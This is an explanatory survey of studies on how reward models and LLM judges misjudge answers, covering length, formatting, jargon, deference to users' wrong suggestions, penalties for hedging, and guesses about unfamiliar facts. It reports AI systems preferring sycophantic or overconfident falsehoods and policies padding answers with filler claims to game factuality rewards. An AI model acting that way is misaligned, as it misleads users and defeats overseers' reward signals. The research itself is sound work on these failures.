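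More labels of the same kind might not help a network learn the right cue. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data. A network that scores length and one that scores quality may disagree only on pairs missing from the dataset, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few examples it takes to teach a reward model to favour a cue. They removed pairs with lists or bold type from a training set, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for a list. It preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. These made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, and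 raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

A small bias appears to grow into a large one here because the added pairs were the only ones with any information about lists, and the list won in all of them. An ideal learner would also have preferred the list every time. So the experiment shows that a reward model learns a visible cue quickly from consistent labels, but not that it exaggerates what the labels contain.

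Pretraining is another source of preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Google's Gemma with ones built on Meta's Llama. Two of them, one on each base, came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. Among answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one variations of "Freedom".

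In the team's training runs, this kind of difference narrowed at first and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of it. The study covers values rather than factual errors, so it does not show whether a base model's tendency to agree with users persists in the same way.

### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reward models and people, testing five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To isolate a feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so that both versions would have the side effects of rewriting.

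Each feature had 100 items. Three people judged each item, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness items themselves, because those questions were about research on language technology and needed expertise.

The team tested four public reward models and three LLM judges. Overall, these graders favoured the version with the added feature in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. The results for the reward models varied widely by feature.

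| Added feature | How often reward models preferred it | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models didn't prefer jargon in most cases, but they showed no clear preference against it, whereas people did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon items. Random choices at the same overall rates would have disagreed on about 48% of them, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon.

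The team also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. The correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, because if reward models had only exaggerated people's mild dislike of these features, their correlation would have been more negative than people's.

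Sycophancy is an exception. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer at roughly the same rate as people, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the items. Much of this disagreement may be noise in the human judgements. The paper's agreement figure implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy items, after the team dropped ties. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the comparison is rough because the raters could also choose a tie.

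The LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But this sycophancy was mostly validation of opinions, not agreement with false statements of fact.

### Whose preferences did the reward models learn?

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork-Reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list structure, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one had jargon.

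They also compared each feature's correlation with the labels in this natural data to its correlation with people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. The two correlations were similar for length, vagueness and sycophancy. The correlation in the natural data was higher for jargon and lower for list structure.

A plausible explanation for the jargon result is that technical terms often come with real expertise in ordinary answers, so labels that favour the expertise also favour the terms. A reward model may then give higher scores for the terms alone, even though people mostly disliked jargon added to an answer for no reason.

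Most of these labels came from models, although the paper describes them as human preferences. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part of the dataset. In the first version, people labelled 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs (17%), GPT-4 labelled about 10%, and ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled about 73%. The four reward models trained on a version with about 5,000 fewer pairs, which changes these shares only slightly.

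The 65.5% and 54.4% figures therefore mostly describe ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM is itself biased. In formatting tests by Zhang and colleagues, it preferred the response with bold type in 98% of pairs that differed only in bolding. Where the four reward models disagree with people, they may be accurately reproducing ArmoRM's preferences. A cleaner test would train a reward model on labels from a group of people, then have the same people judge the rewritten pairs.

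### Which preferences are inherited, and which are magnified?

The reward models' preference for list structure seems to come from their training data, since lists were favoured in the labels and people preferred them about as often as the reward models did. Even a small bonus for lists can decide most of the rewritten pairs, because those pairs differ mainly in structure, while pairs in the training data differ in many ways at once. The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models' choices is therefore not good evidence that the models exaggerated the preference.

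The biases most likely to have been magnified in learning are those involving length and vagueness. For both, the labels in the natural data were close to people's judgements, but the reward models' choices were not. "Magnified" may be too mild a word for length, since people usually preferred the shorter version. Jargon is a mixed case, because the labels had a slight lean and the reward models applied it where people would not.

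There is no sign in these experiments that learning magnified the preference for sycophancy in reward models. This fits the derivation by Shapira and colleagues, in which a lean towards agreement passes from the labels to the scores even when the learning works correctly. If the same holds for false factual beliefs, developers would have to change the labels or correct the score afterwards. For length and vagueness, adding pairs in which the longer or vaguer answer is clearly worse would work better.

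## Which wrong answers do current reward models overrate, and how often?

The most direct test for these faults is to give a reward model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and compare the scores. When the answers differ in little else, good recent reward models usually score the right one higher. They make many more mistakes when the user has suggested the wrong answer or when the right answer sounds unsure, and some also score right answers lower for being long. Most of these tests use very short answers, so there is less evidence on long, fluent errors.

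### Factual errors with no added cue

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well graders spot ordinary factual errors. Each of the benchmark's 475 factual items has a question from a real chatbot user, one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A grader passes an item if it ranks the accurate answer first, so random choices would pass 25%.

| Grader | Type | Factual items passed |
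|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | LLM judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4% |

The best reward model in the table failed 15.4% of the factual items, compared with 3.3% of the benchmark's safety items and 1.6% of the items that test for off-topic answers. A model fails an item if any of the three wrong answers scores higher than the right one. Between about 5% and 15.4% of the wrong answers to factual items therefore outscored the right one, depending on whether each failure involved one wrong answer or all three. These results are from 2025, and newer reward models may do better.

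The benchmark probably overstates how well reward models catch plausible errors. To get inaccurate answers, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary chatbot answers and also told models to insert subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer independently, and the team kept only answers on which both agreed. If one judge missed an error, the answer was dropped, and if both missed it, the answer could enter the benchmark as accurate. The team did spot checks, but this method still selects for errors that a language model can recognise.

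### When the user suggests the wrong answer

None of those questions came with a hint from the user. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how a hint affects five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from Allen AI, and the fifth is an older and much weaker model from 2023, built on the DeBERTa network. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BIG-Bench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

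In the test, each reward model first scored the possible answers to the plain question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is X", and had the model score the answers again. In the boiling-water example, the researchers would keep the question if the model scored 92 °C highest when the hiker simply asked for the temperature. The model would then fail if it scored 108 °C highest after the hiker suggested that answer.

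| Reward model | Agreed when the user suggested a wrong answer | Agreed when the user suggested the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal grader would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five changed a correct ranking about a quarter of the time because the user had suggested a different answer.

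Deferring to the user can be sensible when a grader lacks the information to answer a question. If someone says that a village market opens on Thursdays, a grader with no information about the market should treat that as evidence, because people are often right about such things. Earlier tests counted such cases as sycophancy. Fein and colleagues excluded them in their first step by using only questions on which the reward model had already ranked the right answer first.

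This filter works better for strong reward models than for weak ones. A grader that scores four options at random will put the right one first on a quarter of the questions, and the filter will count all of these as questions the grader can answer. When Fein and colleagues ran the DeBERTa model on the whole of RewardBench 2, it scored 26.4%, which is close to chance. Even on the questions that passed the filter, it failed to put the right answer first in 40% of cases where the user had named that answer. Much of its 63% may therefore be due to instability rather than deference.

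Even a strong reward model may put the right answer first by a tiny margin, and a user's suggestion could tip a near-tie. In another of the paper's tests, moving the right option from first to last in the question's list changed Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy by 24 percentage points on the maths questions but by less than 2 on MMLU. A stricter filter that kept only questions the reward model gets right by a wide margin and in several wordings would probably lower the rates in the table. It seems unlikely to bring the Allen AI model's 58% down to zero.

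Fein and colleagues also measured how often a correct suggestion from the user fixed a ranking that the reward model had got wrong. On MMLU, a wrong suggestion misled Skywork Llama 8B on 24% of the questions it had got right without one, and a correct suggestion fixed the ranking on 43% of those it had got wrong. For the four newer models, correct suggestions helped more often than wrong ones misled in 14 of 16 combinations of model and question set. So their scores don't just follow whatever the user suggests, and ignoring the user's opinion would throw away useful information.

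Four of the five models agreed with wrong suggestions most often on maths. The Allen AI model agreed with 76% of them on GSM8K, compared with 27% on PlausibleQA. This is probably because a reward model can't do any working before it scores a short answer such as "The answer is 42". It has to solve the problem and judge the answer in a single pass, while a fact such as the capital of Peru needs only recall. If so, agreement should do the most damage on questions that take several steps.

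No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether reward models defer to false statements of fact more than their human labellers would. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but most of those questions were about opinions.

### Longer answers that agree or correct

A reply such as "The answer is X" has no explanation, so it tests agreement without any persuasion. Shapira and colleagues used fuller answers to measure the reward tilt. They generated 128 answers for each prompt, half from a model instructed to support the user's view and never correct it, and half from a model instructed to put accuracy first. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. The agreeing answer explains how the body "converts" the tissue,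 and the correction explains why it can't.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, meaning that agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections. Corrections scored higher on the rest. A positive tilt was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" than when the user offered a tentative guess.

These figures describe an older generation of reward models. Shapira and colleagues used three small public models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained only on human comparisons. The three had similar rates, which the researchers take as a sign that using a larger public model doesn't solve the problem by itself. But results for the newer models in the suggestion test ranged from 24% to 58%, so the choice of reward model matters now.

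The instructions also changed more than the answer's position. A model told to support the user will tend to sound warm and confident, while one told to check the facts may sound stiffer or write at a different length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Part of the tilt could therefore be a preference for the style of the agreeing answers. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of truth. In one, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

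The tilt test uses realistic answers but can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. The suggestion test avoids this problem by holding the wording fixed, but nobody would find its answers persuasive. In both tests, the reward models rated agreeable wrong answers above correct ones in a substantial minority of cases, or in a majority for two of the models.

### Hedged and confident answers

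Confidence can make an error more convincing even when the answer doesn't agree with the user. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were. They traced chatbots' tendency to overstate their confidence to this preference.

Fein and colleagues tested the same bias in newer reward models. They began by defining how a grader that is able to judge a question should rank four answers:

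right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

A direct right answer is the most useful. A hedged wrong answer is better than a direct wrong one because it warns the user to check. To hedge an answer, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it and changed nothing else.

The reward models reversed the bottom of this ranking, preferring the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, often by a large margin. On the maths questions, Skywork Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the team ran the tests, preferred the hedged version less than 1% of the time.

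The more serious mistake is ranking a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Adding the hedge to the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest fall was 9.4 points, for the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy was already low, and the largest was 30.6 points, for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the direct wrong answer scored higher more than half the time. Skywork Llama 8B chose the hedged right answer on only 26.5% of the maths questions.

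Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because the hedge in this test gives no reason for doubt and makes a correct answer less useful. People may dislike such answers too. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in cautious answers, though these had the fewest. The reward models may have learned the penalty from labels like these, but the test had no human judges, so it can't show whether they penalise hedging more than people do.

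Skywork Llama 8B penalised hedging almost as often on questions it couldn't answer as on those it could, though a sensible grader would penalise hedging less when it couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Fein and colleagues compared direct and hedged versions of the right answer to MMLU questions. The reward model preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on those it couldn't.

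The one exception was the Allen AI model on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it could answer the question and only 23.5% when it couldn't. This shows that a reward model's score can reflect its own uncertainty, at least on some factual questions. In maths, however, the same model preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time whether or not it could answer the question.

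The researchers also tried explicit labels, as Leng and colleagues had. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which version scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" when it had ranked the answers correctly and "low" when it hadn't. They measured how closely models followed this pattern with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

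| Reward model | Correlation between favoured confidence and correctness |
|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 0.27 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.00 |

Even the best of these is weak. A policy that learned how sure to sound from such a reward would often sound sure when it was wrong. Skywork Llama 8B did best here but also had one of the largest penalties for hedging (27.1 points). The two tests may measure different things, because a label at the end of an answer is less like natural speech than a hedge at the start.

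### Positive words

Reward models might also favour answers simply because they sound positive. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this most thoroughly, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of a word. There were about 128,000 possible replies for the models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

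The team compared the scores with two lists that psychologists use to rate words as positive or negative, and found that positive words scored higher. But "love" is a better answer to this question than "murderers", so the result mostly shows that the reward models interpreted the question correctly. A model that ignored tone and scored only how well each word answered the question would produce the same pattern.

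When the researchers reversed the question and asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher. A reward model with a strong, general bias towards positive words would still have scored those higher, so the test gives little support to the idea that reward models favour cheerfulness regardless of the question.

A few other results might point to a weaker preference. For one reward model, the best short reply found by a search scored 9.4 when the question asked for the greatest thing and 4.6 when it asked for the worst. Replies that called the question subjective also scored well, especially when it asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. However, the gap between 9.4 and 4.6 is poor evidence for that, because Bradley-Terry scores can't be compared across prompts.

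Comparing the models with people gives slightly better evidence. Visitors to the website EloEverything see a pair of items, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues had the reward models score more than 7,000 of the site's items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the reward models was 320th. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and most of the models' other favourites were also emotional words such as "Hope" and "Happiness". However, the site's visitors saw pictures and answered a different question, and they aren't a representative sample of any population.

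The study also found that more common words tended to score higher. When the question was about the best thing, this held for all ten reward models, but for only two after the researchers adjusted for how positive the words were. When the question was about the worst thing, it held for eight after the same adjustment. If the effect extends to factual questions, which the study didn't test, it could favour familiar wrong answers. For example, many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is a more common word than "Canberra".

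A better test of tone for factual errors would write a right and a wrong answer in both a flat and a cheerful style, then check whether cheerfulness makes a reward model score the wrong answer above the right one. Without such a test, the evidence that reward models overrate cheerful falsehoods is much weaker than the evidence that they overrate falsehoods that agree with the user or sound confident.

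### Length can now count against the right answer

The best-known complaint about reward models is that they favour long answers, but newer ones can favour short ones. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K problems, where a solution can be longer without being more or less correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one right solution (171 words on average) and one wrong one (184 words). The same model then expanded the right solution to an average of 477 words.

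| Reward model | Right solution beat the wrong one at normal length | Right solution beat the wrong one after lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias towards longer answers. It couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the right solution higher when that was also the longer one. The four newer models made more mistakes when the right solution was longer. The Allen AI model scored the shorter, wrong solution higher 44% of the time, up from 19% when the lengths were similar. Fein and colleagues describe this as overcorrection, because the developers of these models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length.

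This result doesn't show that newer reward models favour short answers in general, because the long solutions were deliberately padded. Padding is a real fault, though it shouldn't outweigh a wrong result. When the researchers sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each maths problem, length and reward were almost uncorrelated for the four newer models (−0.02 to 0.03), compared with a correlation of 0.30 for the DeBERTa model. On everyday chatbot requests, three of the newer models slightly favoured longer answers and one slightly favoured shorter ones. Overcorrection seems to matter mainly when the right answer is much longer than the wrong one, as it might be when a misconception takes a sentence to state and several paragraphs to correct.

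### Formatting and familiar styles

Long answers often have headings, lists and bold type, and this formatting can also raise a wrong answer's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. The wrong answer opens with "Sure!", uses bold type and several paragraphs, and mixes correct facts about chlorophyll with an invented "autumn hormone". The right answer is two plain sentences. FsfairX, a public reward model, scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the right one.

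Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a predicted 50.4% of people choosing the wrong answer. Even a near tie is bad here, since one answer contains a fabricated discovery. Best-of-N selection between these two would return the wrong answer every time.

Shinoda and colleagues also report results from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better and worse answers in different styles. The better answer is the more elaborately formatted one in the easy setting and the plainer one in the hard setting. Random guessing would score 50% in both.

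| Reward model | Better answer has more formatting | Better answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF (70 billion) | 92.8% | 52.4% |

Formatting made a difference of about 40 points for all three. The largest model, which had the best score on the original RewardBench at the time, still did little better than chance when the better answer was plainly formatted. It probably had some ability to recognise the better answer, but its preference for formatting roughly cancelled this out. The benchmark covers more than factual errors, so these rates aren't estimates of how often the models prefer a well-formatted falsehood to a plain, correct answer.

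Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 answers were of its writing, compared with the other nine. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest correlation suggests that this resemblance is associated with about 14% of the variation in score rankings (0.37 squared). Across all ten language models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size.

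Fein and colleagues call this contamination, but some of the effect could reflect answer quality. All three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the old Llama 2 chat models, which may simply write worse answers. But quality can't easily explain why resembling Gemma 3 12B, which is newer and larger than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made almost no difference to the score. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether a familiar style can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

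### Long, fluent errors

The clearest measurements of the effects of agreement and confidence come from one-sentence answers, where researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. But much of what makes an error plausible needs a longer answer, which can surround one false claim with ten true ones, give a neat explanation for something that never happened, or cite a source that doesn't exist.

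It isn't clear how well reward models would judge such answers. More text gives them more chances to detect a contradiction, and written working might help them with the maths problems that misled them so easily. But a single false sentence could have little effect on the score of a long answer that is otherwise good, as the invented hormone example suggests. RewardBench 2 uses full chatbot answers, but it reports one pass rate for all its factual items and doesn't separate short errors from long ones.

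Some recent evidence on long answers comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which compares several training methods that use rewards designed to measure factual accuracy. Some of these rewards don't come from reward models in the usual sense, because they check an answer's claims against outside sources instead of predicting which answer people would choose.

Several of the rewards did not measure what they were meant to. The reward in the FactGRPO method combines accuracy and relevance, but accuracy dominates, so a policy could raise its score by adding "filler claims". For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims. The reward in FAITH favoured short answers, and the one in FLAME ranked the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained.

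These failures show how hard it is to score the accuracy of a long answer, even with a reward designed only for that. An ordinary reward model has to score accuracy along with everything else people like about an answer, and usually can't look anything up. The failures are different from preferring a confident falsehood, though, because a filler claim can be true and still add nothing.

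## Do reward models hallucinate when they judge facts they do not know?

Many false claims in long answers are about things the reward model has no information about, such as the pressure cooker at the Varnholt hut, but the model still has to return a score. In experiments with a small model, scores for unfamiliar claims drifted towards the labels that unfamiliar claims had in training, whether or not the new claims were true. When those labels were mostly high, false claims scored too high. No one seems to have repeated the central test on a large reward model, but newer studies suggest that larger models have many of the same gaps in knowledge.

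### The best blind guess

The explanation comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. It concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task. Some of those examples need facts that the pretrained model does not have. The network can't work out the right label for each of them, but it can still lower its loss by learning which labels they usually get. The best it can do without the facts is

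blind guess = the one prediction with the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples.

This prediction is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that a model learns it during fine-tuning and defaults to it when a new question is unfamiliar.

A reward model's blind guess is a score. Suppose the model predicts the probability that an answer is right. As with raters' preferences, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the share of examples labelled right. If 70% of the unfamiliar training examples were right, the model gives every unfamiliar answer 0.7, whether it is true or false. That is a reasonable estimate if 70% of the unfamiliar answers it scores later are also right, but far too high if only 30% are.

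Kang and colleagues first tested the idea on models that write answers, all built on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They measured how familiar each question was by asking the pretrained model. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the right letter. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones.

In one MMLU test, the right answers to the model's unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another test, with a second model, they were all B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

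In a test on TriviaQA, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, while a control model learned to give that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions. Only the first model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. Which training questions had that answer therefore mattered more than how many did.

### Scores that follow the labels

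The reward model test used the same two question sets. The network received a question and an answer, and had to predict 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Half of the answers to familiar training questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the data and all wrong in the other.

On familiar test questions, the reward models scored right answers well above wrong ones. This gap narrowed as the questions became less familiar. The scores of right and wrong answers both moved towards 1 after training on the first version and towards 0 after training on the second. The paper shows this in charts but does not give the rates.

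The result is good evidence that labels on unfamiliar examples can control a reward model's scores. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the training data were so lopsided. In the first version, every unfamiliar question was paired with a right answer, so the network learned a rule that was true of all its training data. Real training sets mix right and wrong answers to obscure questions, which should make the bias in either direction weaker.

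In the NAACL conference version of the study, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) list as a limitation that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. For that version, they also repeated experiments with a second base model, Mistral 7B, but only for models that write answers, not reward models.

### Biographies and plots

The team then examined how such scores affect a policy. The tasks were to write a short biography of a named person and describe the premise of a film or book. FActScore, an automatic system that splits a text into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia, supplied the labels. Each true fact earned +2 and each false one −3.

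FActScore was too slow and expensive to use during reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained reward models to imitate it. Each one had a part that split an answer into facts and a part that predicted whether each fact was true. The two reward models differed in where their 10,000 labelled training examples came from:

- The "standard" reward model learned from answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.
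- The "conservative" reward model learned from answers written by Llama 2 7B, the model that it was itself built on.

The conservative version relies on a model's tendency to make things up when it lacks the facts. If Llama 2 writes the training answers, its claims about obscure people will mostly be false, so a reward model built on Llama 2 will learn to give such claims low scores. GPT-3.5 has different knowledge, so some of its claims about obscure people are true but unfamiliar to Llama 2, and training on these teaches the reward model to give unfamiliar claims higher scores.

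The standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward for the starting policy's answers on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. The researchers then trained a policy against each reward model. The table gives the average share of true facts in the answers.

| Task | Supervised training only | Then trained with the standard reward | Then trained with the conservative reward |
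|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Even the standard reward model made the policy more accurate, so a reward that overrates unfamiliar claims can still be better than none. The conservative reward model did much better, especially on plots, where the share of false facts fell to 20%, compared with 46% under the standard one. The two policies produced about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, the model that had only supervised training invented a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained on the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and nearly right.

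Overestimating the chance that a detail is true does more harm here than underestimating it. Suppose a true detail earns a reward of 2, a false one loses 3, and the policy could add a detail that has a 30% chance of being true. Its real expected reward is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5, so the policy should leave it out. If the reward model puts the chance at 70%, the expected reward becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, and the policy learns to add such details. If the reward model underestimates the chance, the policy learns to leave out details that might have been true.

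These reward models learned from fact checks instead of human comparisons. FActScore makes mistakes, but not from a preference for agreement or a confident tone. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can overrate plausible errors even when human preferences have not biased the labels.

### Other reasons for the gain

Lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference between the two reward models. The conservative one was trained on text from the same base model that the policy was built on, so its training data was more like the text it later scored. This could have helped it, because networks tend to do better on inputs like those they were trained on.

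Reward models seem sensitive to changes in the answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small public reward model on pairs of summaries. When everything was in English, 72.3% of its choices matched people's preferences. Machine-translating the source texts into French, Spanish or German lowered this only to 70.3%, but translating the summaries lowered it to 65.7%.

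Style probably matters less in the experiment on biographies, because the reward model judged single facts taken from each answer. A sentence such as "She was born in Leeds" has little style to recognise. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 may still make different kinds of factual mistakes.

GPT-3.5 may also have been right more often. A reward model trained on a more accurate writer's claims would learn that claims are true more often, whether familiar or not, and would overrate a less accurate writer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a related problem in graders that estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a right answer. This chance depends on which model finishes the solution. The scores were too high when a weak model finished it, and more so on problems unlike the training set.

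A cleaner experiment would keep GPT-3.5 as the writer and remove only the true facts that Llama 2 does not know. If the overestimates disappeared, that would strongly support the blind-guess account. If they persisted, resemblance or the general rate of truth would be the better explanation. The published comparison changes all of these at once, so the improvement from 0.54 to 0.80 is better evidence that the training method works than that the theory behind it is correct.

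### What changes with human comparisons

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers, so its blind guess takes a different form. If it gave every unfamiliar answer the same score, it would predict a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every unfamiliar pair. It can usually do better by using how the answers are written. Suppose people chose the more detailed answer in 70% of the unfamiliar pairs, and the model could detect nothing else useful. The loss would then be smallest if the model scored the more detailed answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

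This extension of the theory predicts that reward models rely more on visible cues when they lack the facts. The little evidence available does not clearly support it. In the hedging tests by Fein and colleagues, one reward model's preference for direct wording barely changed when it lacked the answer, while another's weakened on factual questions, the opposite of the prediction.

### Judging whether an answer hangs together

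A grader can check whether an answer is coherent without knowing the facts. An invented biography, for example, can have consistent dates and a sensible order of events. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models for mathematics mostly judge this kind of consistency. These models learned from correctness labels, not preferences.

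The main test used best-of-N selection, but the researchers deleted the question or replaced it with a different one before the reward model scored the solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of the selected answers on four sets of maths problems.

| Reward model and number of answers | No selection | Right question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
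| Llama-3.1-8B outcome model, N = 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

With the question deleted, the Skywork model kept almost all of its gain and the Llama model kept about 70%. The researchers conclude that the reward models hardly rely on the question. But a worked solution usually restates the important numbers, so a grader can often reconstruct the problem from it. A mismatched question also removed nearly all of the gain (last column), so these reward models do compare the solution with the question when there is one.

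Earlier reward models trained on preferences did worse at matching answers to questions. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built pairs of similar prompts with different good answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour mixing, and the other asks for those in additive mixing. Given one prompt, the reward model had to score the good answer to that prompt above the good answer to the other. Reward models built on LLaMa-7B did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a sample of 100, the majority vote of three of the researchers was right 82.8% of the time.

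Much of this failure must have a cause other than ignorance. On prompts that included a news story and asked for a summary of it, the reward models scored only 47.7%. Recognising that a summary about a couple in Devon does not belong to a story about a storm in New York takes no outside knowledge. In normal training, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a network can often predict which one people preferred while making little use of the prompt. Tests by LeVine and colleagues fit this explanation, since accuracy fell less than they expected even when they turned the prompts into random words.

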